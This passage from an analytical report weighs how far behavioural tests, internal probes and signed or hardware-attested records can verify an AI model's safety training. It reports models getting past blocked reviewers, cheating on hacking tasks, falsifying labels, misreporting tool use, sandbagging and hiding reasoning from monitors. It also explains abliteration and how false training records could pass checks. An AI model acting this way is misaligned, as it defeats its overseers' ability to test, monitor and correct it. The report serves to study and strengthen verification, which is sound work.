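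If security is to be relaxed only after verification, the verifier has to test the model in the kind of work it will do. Confirming that the developer gave it safety training isn't enough, because the open-weight models in Plaut's study had received such training and were still careless agents. The test also has to come after the last change to the weights, because any further training, even in mathematics, can make the result out of date. Given Plaut's 84%, a shorter second check might be enough after minor retraining, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

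In the calculation behind the verification view, the probability at which lighter security becomes worthwhile depends on Du − Dt, the difference between the expected losses from a model whose training doesn't work and one whose training does. Researchers have measured something close to this difference for refusals in small open models, but there isn't enough public evidence for even a rough figure for frontier-model agents that might leave their assigned task. Until a developer publishes a comparison of the standard and helpful-only versions of its model, anyone who relaxes containment because of safety training is guessing how much that training reduces expected losses.

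## Whether tests can reveal a model's safety training

An outside examiner usually gets a finished model and cannot see how the developer trained it. The examiner can give the model requests and tasks and, with enough access, measure what happens inside it. These tests can show how the model behaves now. Inferring its training from that behaviour is harder, because different kinds of training can produce the same answers.

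### What behaviour can show

The simplest test, a list of harmful requests, is good at detecting a model without refusals because its answers differ so much from those of a model that refuses. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, removed the refusals from two small open-weight models and had another AI model rate the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. One of the original models averaged 1.04 on a standard set of requests, while the altered versions of both models scored roughly 4.6 to 5. A few dozen requests would be enough to tell such models apart.

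A model's refusal is weaker evidence about its safety training than its compliance. The refusal may come from a classifier, from a system prompt that tells the model to be careful, or from training on the same requests used in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a precaution against the last of these. OpenAI had AI attackers write prompts designed to get around refusals, and took half of the prompts from an attacker whose work it had kept out of Astra's training. An examiner couldn't confirm from Astra's answers that this work had been kept out.

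Examiners can test agents by giving them a difficult task and access to a forbidden way of completing it. OpenAI ran three such tests on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with both models at maximum reasoning effort and without the usual system safeguards.

| Situation | Forbidden shortcut | Sol took it | Astra took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety reviewer has blocked a command | Retry the command or get around the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
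| The agent meets an access error or content restriction | Find another way past the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| A hacking problem is extremely hard | Attack an off-limits server that holds a copy of the answer | 55.4% | 0% |

The hacking problems were among the hardest in ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident. Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time, so it mostly failed instead of cheating. (Sol's 55.4% is higher than the 48.2% in the launch commentary on this evaluation.) OpenAI built the other two tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on them.

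These results are good evidence that behaviour changed, but they can't identify the cause. Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed the pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning, among other things.

Results like these also depend heavily on the instructions, so two honest examiners could test the same weights and report very different failure rates. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they more explicitly ruled it out, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

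The system prompt can hide differences in training too. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, Sol caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. When the system prompt included a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. An examiner studying the weights should test without such a policy, while someone deciding whether to use the product should test with it.

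All these tests check for a failure that somebody has already imagined. In an automated alignment audit, an AI auditor holds many conversations with the model, or reads records of its work, and reports anything that looks wrong. The auditor can cover far more material than people could read, but it will still miss misconduct that looks like ordinary work.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A higher failure rate would make the result even less likely, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%.

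A failure rate of 1% is still compatible with 300 clean trials. At that rate, a developer that runs a million agent tasks each week would have 10,000 failures, so it learns very little from the trials about whether next week will be safe.

As a rule of thumb, if a model has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The earlier illustration of the case for stricter security used a safety-trained model that tries to escape once in 10,000 tasks. An examiner would need about 30,000 trials without an escape attempt to support that figure, and about three million to support a rate of one in a million.

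A test with too few runs can miss rare failures. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labeling data, and Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100. An examiner who stopped after 300 runs of Astra would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo also ran 20,000 trials in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, and found no falsified labels. That puts the upper limit on the falsification rate for this version of the task at about 0.015%.

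The calculation assumes that every trial gives new information. If an examiner runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and the model's choice depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 300 trials give little more information than ten. With no failures in ten independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 26%.

The limit also applies only to situations like the ones tested. More trials of the same kind make the estimate more precise, but they don't extend it to new kinds of work. OpenAI's long-running model passed its tests before internal use, then failed in ways those tests didn't cover.

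### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness can make a clean test record almost worthless. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it thinks it is being tested and breaks the rules 10% of the time otherwise. It recognises 99% of test tasks and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. It would have a 74% chance of passing all 300 tasks in an evaluation. If it did, the examiner would conclude that its failure rate is below 1%, but it would fail 9.5% of the time in real use.

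The recognition numbers are close to what OpenAI has measured. The bad behaviour is invented, and nobody has shown that any current model follows this pattern.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, studied at OpenAI, for testing a new model on real conversations that users had with an earlier one, with identifying details removed. The method cuts off each conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then grades that reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. Because the prompts are real, they contain few of the clues that could help a model recognise an artificial test.

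The researchers used GPT-5.2 to compare these simulated conversations with real use and with ordinary tests. They had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify each record as coming from a test or not. They also searched the model's written reasoning for passages about being in a test of its alignment and for passages about how a grader or overseer might judge it.

| Setting | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
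|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 98.9–100% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.84–76.0% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | Within 2.6 times the real rate |
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |

The 5.1% comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the same study.

The column on labelling shows what the model could recognise when asked. The lower figures for its reasoning are a better guide to how often it thought about tests while it worked, provided it writes such thoughts down. The clues that gave tests away were often crude, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py". Some real conversations also looked like tests because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

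The simulation also produced forecasts that OpenAI could check after release. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In the categories that allowed a comparison, when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

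Its largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator but presents the action as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the simulated and real systems. But an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

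Rare failures are the main gap. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. These rare cases may matter most for containment, since a single escape can do a lot of damage.

Outsiders also lack the real conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The estimates are still useful for comparing chatbots, but WildChat contains nothing like a modern agent's work on a company's servers.

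Agents are harder to simulate because their tools respond to what they do. To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff and had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

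This makes it less likely that Astra only appeared to improve because it suspected it was being tested. It doesn't rule this out, because the check can only remove cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion. In Apollo's own tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

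### Hidden underperformance

A model can also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a problem even for people who would ignore safety training and base security on a model's capabilities, because they rely on tests to measure those capabilities.

OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then read Astra's written reasoning for signs that the wrong answers were deliberate. When OpenAI also told Astra and another model, Sol, to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On an internal programming test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

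Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result shows an ability rather than a habit. When OpenAI merely mentioned that a monitor was reading the reasoning, Astra didn't hide its underperformance. But in another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack the off-limits server from the hacking test. After learning that a monitor could see only its reasoning, Astra wrote much less of it, and none during some successful attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

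A model's actions reveal less when the misbehaviour is a wrong answer, because a deliberate error can look exactly like an honest one. Models are also coming to need written reasoning less. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

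Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who led the deployment-simulation study, as "very worried" that Astra is already sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. The tests described here can neither confirm nor rule out his suspicion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

### Looking for refusals inside the model

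The main alternative is to measure the model's internal activity. As a model reads a request, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these lists for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, then compare the averages:

refusal direction = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests.

Suppose a model represented each request with only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference, (4, 0), is the direction that separates them, and it involves only the first number. If someone edits the weights so that every layer leaves the first number at zero, both kinds of request average (0, 2). Later layers no longer receive the signal that would have led to a refusal, so the model answers. This edit, called abliteration, needs no further training. Real models use thousands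 of numbers, and recent research suggests that refusal can involve several directions.

An examiner with the weights could look for this direction, but Kabir and Tiganj's experiment shows why treating it as a sign of safety training would be risky. They altered the same two models, one Qwen and one Llama, in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers to 64 requests; reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge gave the highest rewards to the answers that broke a safety policy most seriously; and abliteration.

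All three produced models that complied with almost everything, but the models differed in other ways.

| Alteration | Judges harmful requests to be harmful | Harm score before and after a safety reminder | Effect of restoring the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | About as well as the original | Qwen 4.99 to 1.53; Llama 4.98 to 2.56 | Partial repair |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Much worse than the original | Qwen 4.54 to 4.29; Llama 4.83 to 4.78 | Almost none |
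| Abliteration | Somewhat worse in Qwen, nearly as well in Llama | Moderate fall in Qwen, larger fall in Llama | Strong repair |

The reinforcement-learning models are the hardest for an examiner to assess. When the researchers asked them to assess a harmful request, they rated it as a policy violation and indicated that a safe assistant should refuse, but they complied when given the same request directly. Yong and Bach had found the same gap between recognising harm and refusing. An examiner should therefore not accept a model's description of its rules as evidence that it follows them.

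The safety reminder was an instruction to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe. Adding it to the reinforcement-learning version of Qwen brought the harm score most of the way back to normal. An examiner who left a similar reminder in the system prompt could therefore pass a model that complies with almost any request without it.

The internal activity of the same models also stayed closest to that of the originals, and it kept much of the original difference between harmful and harmless requests. An examiner who found this pattern might correctly infer that the model had once received safety training, but would be wrong to infer that it would refuse harmful requests.

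Supervised fine-tuning was much easier to notice, at least in this crude form. Llama's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 84.6% to 0.7%, and Qwen's from 71.3% to 9.1%. Any routine test of ability would have shown that something was wrong.

Kabir and Tiganj also used reinforcement learning on just eight requests from a single category, such as violence or security risks. Most of the resulting models complied with harmful requests across all 16 categories tested, and training on privacy requests was the main exception. Examiners may therefore be able to use a broad refusal test to detect an alteration aimed at one field. Developers who train a version to refuse less in cybersecurity risk making it refuse less in other fields too. The study covers only two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, so neither conclusion is certain to hold for frontier models.

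### Can examiners recognise the training method?

Different training methods leave different internal traces. In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained each of three open models on the same data with three methods: imitating example answers, imitating examples that included written reasoning, and learning to prefer some answers over others. In all three models, training with written reasoning produced a different internal pattern of refusal from the other two methods.

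However, the parts of the network that mattered most varied from one model to another. The researchers could interpret the patterns because they had trained every version themselves. An examiner with a single unfamiliar model has no versions with known training to compare it to, and no standard pattern that would identify safety training.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is more promising. An examiner who has the weights from before and after a stage of training can run the same prompts through both and attribute any difference to that stage. Kabir and Tiganj compared trained models with the originals and found that reinforcement learning mostly changed the later layers, while supervised fine-tuning changed activity throughout the network.

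Such comparisons can sometimes also show what the training was about. In 2025, researchers compared models before and after training on narrow subjects. The difference in internal activity revealed the subject, even when the models were given unrelated text. But this trace largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training, as a real developer normally would.

A comparison with the predecessor can therefore show that a stage of training changed how the model handles harmful requests, and roughly where. It usually can't recover the training examples or the scoring rules. The examiner also needs the developer's records to confirm that the earlier weights are the predecessor's.

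### Blind trials of auditors

Much of the worry about hidden behaviour goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts that provoked it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely and hide the behaviour better.

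Those models are now old, and the researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately. The paper showed that a hidden rule can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training creates one. Anthropic reported a few months later that a simple detector reading the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they would misbehave. It warned that planted behaviour might be unusually easy to detect this way.

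In a blind trial, the auditors don't know what they are looking for, which is closer to an examiner's real position. In an early trial at Anthropic in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting errors in the AI models that grade answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Later trials used AI agents as auditors or had auditors look for concealed ability.

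| Trial | What the model concealed | Auditors' access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | The aim of exploiting graders' errors | Three teams had the weights and training data, and one could only send the model prompts | The three teams with full access found the aim, and the other team didn't |
| Anthropic's auditing agents, 2025 | The same aim | An AI agent could question the model and read its internal activity | The agent found the aim in 13% of single attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled many attempts |
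| AISI's sandbagging games, 2025 | Deliberate underperformance by some of five models | A team could question the models, examine their internal activity and retrain them | The team couldn't reliably tell which models were underperforming |
| AuditBench, 2026 | One of 14 unwelcome behaviours in each of 56 models | An AI agent had various sets of tools | Success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour |

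Access clearly mattered in the trial by Marks and colleagues, but the three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show whether an examiner with only the weights would do as well. The auditing agent's low success rate suggests that looking inside a model isn't enough by itself, although an AI agent in 2025 was surely a weaker investigator than a team of specialists.

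AISI's games are more discouraging. One team prepared the models, and another tried to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. These models imitated a weaker model well enough to go undetected in behavioural tests. Methods that read the models' internal activity looked more promising but were also unreliable.

After the games, AISI found that retraining the underperforming models on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore their full performance. This also improved some honest models, so a higher score after retraining doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. A developer who bases containment on capability may not need that proof, because the higher score is the one that matters for security.

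On AuditBench, a set of test models from Anthropic researchers and others, an auditing agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts for the model under examination. Tools for reading the model's internal activity sometimes helped. Behaviour was harder to find when the researchers had taught it by demonstration than when they had trained the model on documents describing it. Training the model more thoroughly not to confess also made the behaviour harder to find.

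In these trials, unlike in a real examination, all the auditors knew that something might be hidden, and the models' makers knew the right answer. But the auditors also had to find a particular secret, which is probably much harder than telling safety-trained models from ordinary helpful-only ones.

### Do tests establish training, behaviour or neither?

Tests can establish how a model behaves under stated conditions, down to a stated failure rate, but not which training produced that behaviour. Kabir and Tiganj's models show that even the internal marks of safety training can remain after a model stops refusing requests.

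Bad test results are more informative than good ones. If a model answers nearly every harmful request, with no filter or unusual prompt involved, then a developer's claim that it has working refusal training is false. The developer may still have given the model that training, since later changes can undo it. A model that passes could have learned to refuse in several ways, or it could be behaving well because it recognises the test.

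The calculation of when to relax security depended mainly on the share of models without safety training that pass the tests anyway. A plain refusal test should bring that share close to zero for models that don't refuse harmful requests. Nobody has a reliable estimate for models that recognise tests or behave well only in familiar situations, but the blind trials suggest the share could be high.

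An accurate test certificate would therefore be narrow. It might state that a particular set of weights, running without filters, completed 30,000 tasks resembling ordinary office work without leaving its assigned scope. It would also report how often the model showed signs of recognising a test and what access the examiner had. This could justify giving the model more access for office work, with monitoring in case it leaves its scope more often than the test suggested. The certificate would provide little evidence about how the model behaves in hacking exercises, and none about whether the developer had carried out the safety training it described.

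## Whether records can prove what training a model received

Behavioural tests can't establish which training a developer gave a model, so a verifier has to look at records. The most common record is a model card, in which the developer describes the model's intended uses, test results and risks. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) that readers have to take a model card at face value, because nothing prevents the publisher from lying. Cards are also often vague about training data. Even an honest card can become wrong if the developer retrains the model without updating the text.

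Other kinds of evidence leave less to trust.

| Evidence | What it adds | What the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer's description of the training | The whole description |
| Signed record | Proof of who made the claim, and that the files haven't changed since | That the developer described the training truthfully |
| Hardware attestation | A statement from a chip that certain software ran on certain data and produced these weights | The chip's maker and the security of the machine |
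| Partial re-computation | A check that repeating parts of the training gives the recorded result | The parts nobody repeated |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A mathematical check that can keep the data and weights secret | That the proof covers the training that really took place |

### Signed records

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one number in a model's weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

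A developer can use hashes to make a training record in three steps:

1. It hashes the training data, the code and settings, the starting weights and the resulting weights.
2. It puts the hashes into one record and signs the record with a private key that only it holds.
3. A verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the files it has received, and compares the results with the record.

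*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes also recording the software versions, the type of chip, the start and end times, and a hash of the training logs. If the developer publishes the record in a log that allows additions but no deletions, it can't quietly replace the record after an incident.

The developer can create a record of its training data without revealing the data. It can hash each document, hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single hash represents the whole collection. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove later that one document was in a collection of 15 million, the developer needs to show only that document and about 24 hashes.

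Signing also takes little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed a Llama model with 8 billion weights in 1.5 seconds, and one with 405 billion in 32 minutes. The time required therefore doesn't explain why so few developers sign their models. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads, but they had signed fewer than 2% of the models there.

A signature on a training record is just as valid if the record is false. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for such records. Its sample record for training data has one field for whether all the data is licensed and another for how many poisoned documents a screening found. A developer could enter "true" and "0" without checking either.

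### A safety-trained model with later fine-tuning

Suppose a developer gives a model safety training and signs a record listing the starting weights, the safety data and the resulting weights, whose hash begins with b3f0. Testers find that the model refuses harmful requests. The developer then trains the model on mathematics, which changes the weights, and their hash now begins with e812. Yong and Bach found that this kind of training can remove most of a model's refusals, so the verifier needs to know about it.

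| What the verifier checks | Does the later training show? |
|---|---|
| Only the signature on the original record | No. The record is still valid, but it describes different weights |
| The hash of the current weights against the original record | Yes. The hashes e812 and b3f0 don't match |
| A new record that lists b3f0 as the starting weights and includes the mathematics data | Yes. The developer trained the model again after the test |
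| A new record for e812 that lists the safety data but leaves out b3f0 and the mathematics data | No. The signature is valid and the hash matches |

In the last row, the records don't link the new weights to the old ones. A developer can easily omit this link if the format doesn't require it. In Sharif's draft, the record for a model's weights points to a record of its training data but has no field for the weights that training started from. The draft has a separate record for compressing a model but none for fine-tuning it. A developer could therefore sign the mathematics-trained weights, point to the original data, and pass every check.

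A verifier can treat a missing link as a failure. Tan and colleagues propose a checkpoint that every model must pass before a company uses it. The checkpoint allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it if the evidence is incomplete. This would catch a developer that leaves the field blank, but not one that fills it with a false hash. The proposal is a position paper with no test results yet.

Fine-tuning can leave the original weights untouched. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers train a small set of additional weights and store them in a separate file called an adapter. A verifier who hashed only the main file would get the expected hash, even though the adapter had changed how the model behaved. The record therefore has to cover every file that affects the model's answers.

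### Attestation by hardware

Hardware attestation makes it harder to sign a false record, because a chip produces the signature and the developer doesn't hold the key. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe an early proof of concept called AICert. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, built it with Mithril Security, a startup. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers:

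1. As the machine starts, the chip stores hashes of the firmware and the main system files. Anyone who has altered them will produce different hashes.
2. The system hashes the training code and data.
3. The machine fine-tunes the model, and the system hashes the resulting weights.
4. The chip signs a certificate that ties all of these hashes together.

If a training run used both safety data and mathematics data, a developer using this system couldn't get a certificate that listed only the safety data. The developer could still fine-tune the model on an ordinary machine, but the new weights would have no certificate.

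The developer could get around this if the verifier looks only at the latest certificate. It could take its secretly altered weights to the certified machine and give them a tiny amount of safety training, too little to change anything. The certificate would truthfully list safety data. To catch this, the verifier has to demand a certificate for the starting weights too, and for every earlier stage back to the beginning of training. AICert couldn't provide the full set because it covered only fine-tuning.

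Aguirre and Millet claim too much when they write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. A certificate is still valid if the data was poisoned, and they list detecting poisoned data as a problem the project hadn't addressed. No outside party had audited AICert when they published it.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that connects the certificates. It runs each stage of a model's development inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a machine that even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read or change. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so a verifier can follow the chain back from the finished model and notice if a stage is missing. In the example, the certificate for e812 would lead to b3f0 and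 then to the original safety training.

In preliminary tests on small models, including the 2018 language model BERT, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Atlas isn't designed to defend against physical attacks on the hardware, or against attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing. Frontier developers often control the machines they train on, so a verifier who doesn't trust the developer can't ignore these attacks.

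Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* presents Laminator and its successor. Laminator can certify that a particular model came from particular data, settings and architecture. Certification added at most 0.32% to training time, but Laminator ran only small models and did not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train large ones.

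*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which extends the protection to an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Asokan reports tests on models with up to 8 billion weights, in which certifying fine-tuning added between 0.09% and 1.35% to the running time. Hashing a large dataset stored on disk added roughly 63% to 70% to the time for processing it, but a developer has to do this only once per dataset.

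PAL\*M's certificate for fine-tuning includes the starting model and any adapter, so it supplies the link missing from the example. PAL\*M also certifies the conversion of data before training. This matters because an auditor may have read the safety examples in their original form, while the training software used a processed version with a different hash. Without a certificate connecting the two versions, the auditor can't tell whether the model was trained on the examples the auditor read.

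### Checking by repeating parts of the training

A verifier that doesn't want to rely on special hardware could train the model again and compare the weights. This would take as much computation as the original training, and even repeating the same training usually gives slightly different weights because of small differences in how chips round numbers.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposed a check that takes less computation, originally to let developers show that a model was theirs and not stolen. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training, along with the data and settings used between saves. The verifier picks some of these intervals, reruns only those, and checks that each result is close to the next saved weights. A thief who has only the finished model doesn't have this history, and the researchers expected that inventing one would take at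 least as much computation as real training.

Other researchers soon found ways to fake a training history with less computation. The check has to tolerate small differences, and in 2022 Zhang and colleagues exploited this by slightly changing the data until a fake history fell within the tolerance. In 2023, Fang and colleagues published further attacks that worked under many different settings of the check. Asokan cites both papers and describes the method as error-prone and not robust.

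In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud adapted the idea to help a verifier confirm which data had produced a model. They added two checks that make fake histories harder to construct. First, the developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use, which leaves it less freedom to search for a convenient history. Second, because a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, the verifier checks the saved weights for this improvement on the data in the record. If there is none, the model probably didn't train on that data at that point. In the researchers' experiments, these checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

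As Meiklejohn and colleagues note, however, the verifier needs the whole training dataset, which most developers won't hand over.

Sampling is also more likely to catch a large deception than a small one. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer used different data from what it recorded in ten of them. A verifier who repeats 50 random segments has about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and would have to repeat about 260 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random sampling tends to miss the training that removes a model's refusals because that training can be very short. A verifier can improve the odds by repeating all of the post-training, which for some models is much shorter than pretraining.

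### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose Ben is colour-blind and holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. Ana wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. Ben puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million.

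To prove a claim about training, a developer first publishes hashes that commit it to particular weights and data. Software then turns the training calculation into a huge set of equations. The developer proves that its secret numbers satisfy the equations without showing the verifier those numbers. Random challenges make a false proof almost certain to fail.

Generating these proofs takes far longer than the calculation itself. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves one step of LoRA fine-tuning, including the weight update. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that it needed about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days. This speed might be acceptable for a short round of safety training on a small model, but it is impractical for training a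 frontier model.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, claim times of 17 to 31 seconds per step for LoRA fine-tuning, and a final proof that a verifier can check in under 0.2 seconds. This would be a large improvement, but other researchers should reproduce it before anyone relies on it. The paper contains long passages on unrelated subjects, such as recognising gestures from Wi-Fi signals, which is a reason to be cautious about its claims.

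A developer can avoid most of the computation by proving how a model scores on a test instead of how it was trained. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) present a way to do this in *zkLLMPoT*, and the test could be one of refusals. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Despite its name, short for "proof of training", the method proves nothing about how the developer trained the model. The auditor can trust the test result without seeing the weights, but the result still has the usual weaknesses of a behavioural test.

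#### The design for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published their design for frontier models in June 2026. They argue that verification shouldn't depend on chips from a handful of companies, especially under an international agreement, and that purpose-built chips would take six to ten years to develop and install.

In this scheme, an auditor checks randomly chosen training steps instead of every step. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, data and starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, and an independent device records hashes of the traffic between machines. The developer then has to repeat the steps the auditor chooses and prove that the results match the hashes it published. It can't invent a step afterwards because its hashes and the device's already exist.

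The proofs would also cover the calculations the GPUs actually performed. Earlier systems first convert a model to simpler whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation.

The researchers estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time. An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at around 500,000 times the cost of the training.

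| System | What it proves | Largest model | Reported cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL\*M | Fine-tuning, through hardware | 8 billion weights | 0.09–1.35% more time | Built |
| *VeriLoRA* | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds per step | Built |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A test score | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations | Prototype |
| Design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Random steps of pretraining | 405 billion weights | 2–10% of training cost | Projected |

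The method in the last row is still only a plan, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, was done correctly in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Nobody has done this for a complete language model, and the researchers' first target is a model with just one million weights. They think a proof of concept could be ready in about three years. Hardware faults would also cause perhaps 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and an auditor would have to tell these apart from cheating.

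The design also covers only pretraining, and safety training happens afterwards. A proof of pretraining would make the start of the chain of records trustworthy, but it wouldn't show that the developer had taught the model to refuse anything.

### What a valid record leaves open

Even a perfect proof shows only that a certain procedure, run on certain data, produced certain weights. It doesn't show whether the data taught safety norms, which depends on its content, or whether the model learned them, which has to be judged from its behaviour. The models in Plaut's study were careless despite their safety training, and a valid record of that training wouldn't have changed how they behaved.

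Somebody therefore has to look at the data, which is difficult if the developer keeps it secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on random examples inside the proof, so that a developer could show what share of its data the classifier flags. The same method could show that, say, 5% of a dataset consists of refusals, but not that they were good refusals, and it could easily miss a small amount of harmful data. According to Sharif, about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to compromise a model of any size. An auditor who checked 10,000 random documents out of 15 million would have an 85% chance of missing all 250.

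Records are more useful when a verifier combines them with tests. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 models had safety training that worked, and lighter security was worthwhile only if the probability that a model was one of them was above 98.4%. Suppose 40 of the other 100 never went through safety training, while 60 did but learned little from it. A perfect check of the records removes the 40, which leaves 900 good models out of 960, or 93.8%. The behavioural test alone, which 855 of the good models and 20 of the bad ones passed, gave 97.7%. With both checks, 855 good models and 12 bad ones remain, so the probability is 98.6%, which is high enough to justify lighter security.

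Records can also make the tests more reliable. For example, OpenAI could use them to support its claim that it kept some test material out of Astra's training. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe how a developer could prove that an item was not in the data it committed to, without revealing the rest. This would show that the exact test prompts were absent, but not that paraphrases were, since a reworded prompt has a different hash.

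### When the model generates its own training data

Most of these methods assume that the training data exists before training begins. But in reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the data during training. A developer can hash the tasks in advance but not the model's attempts at them, which change as the weights change.

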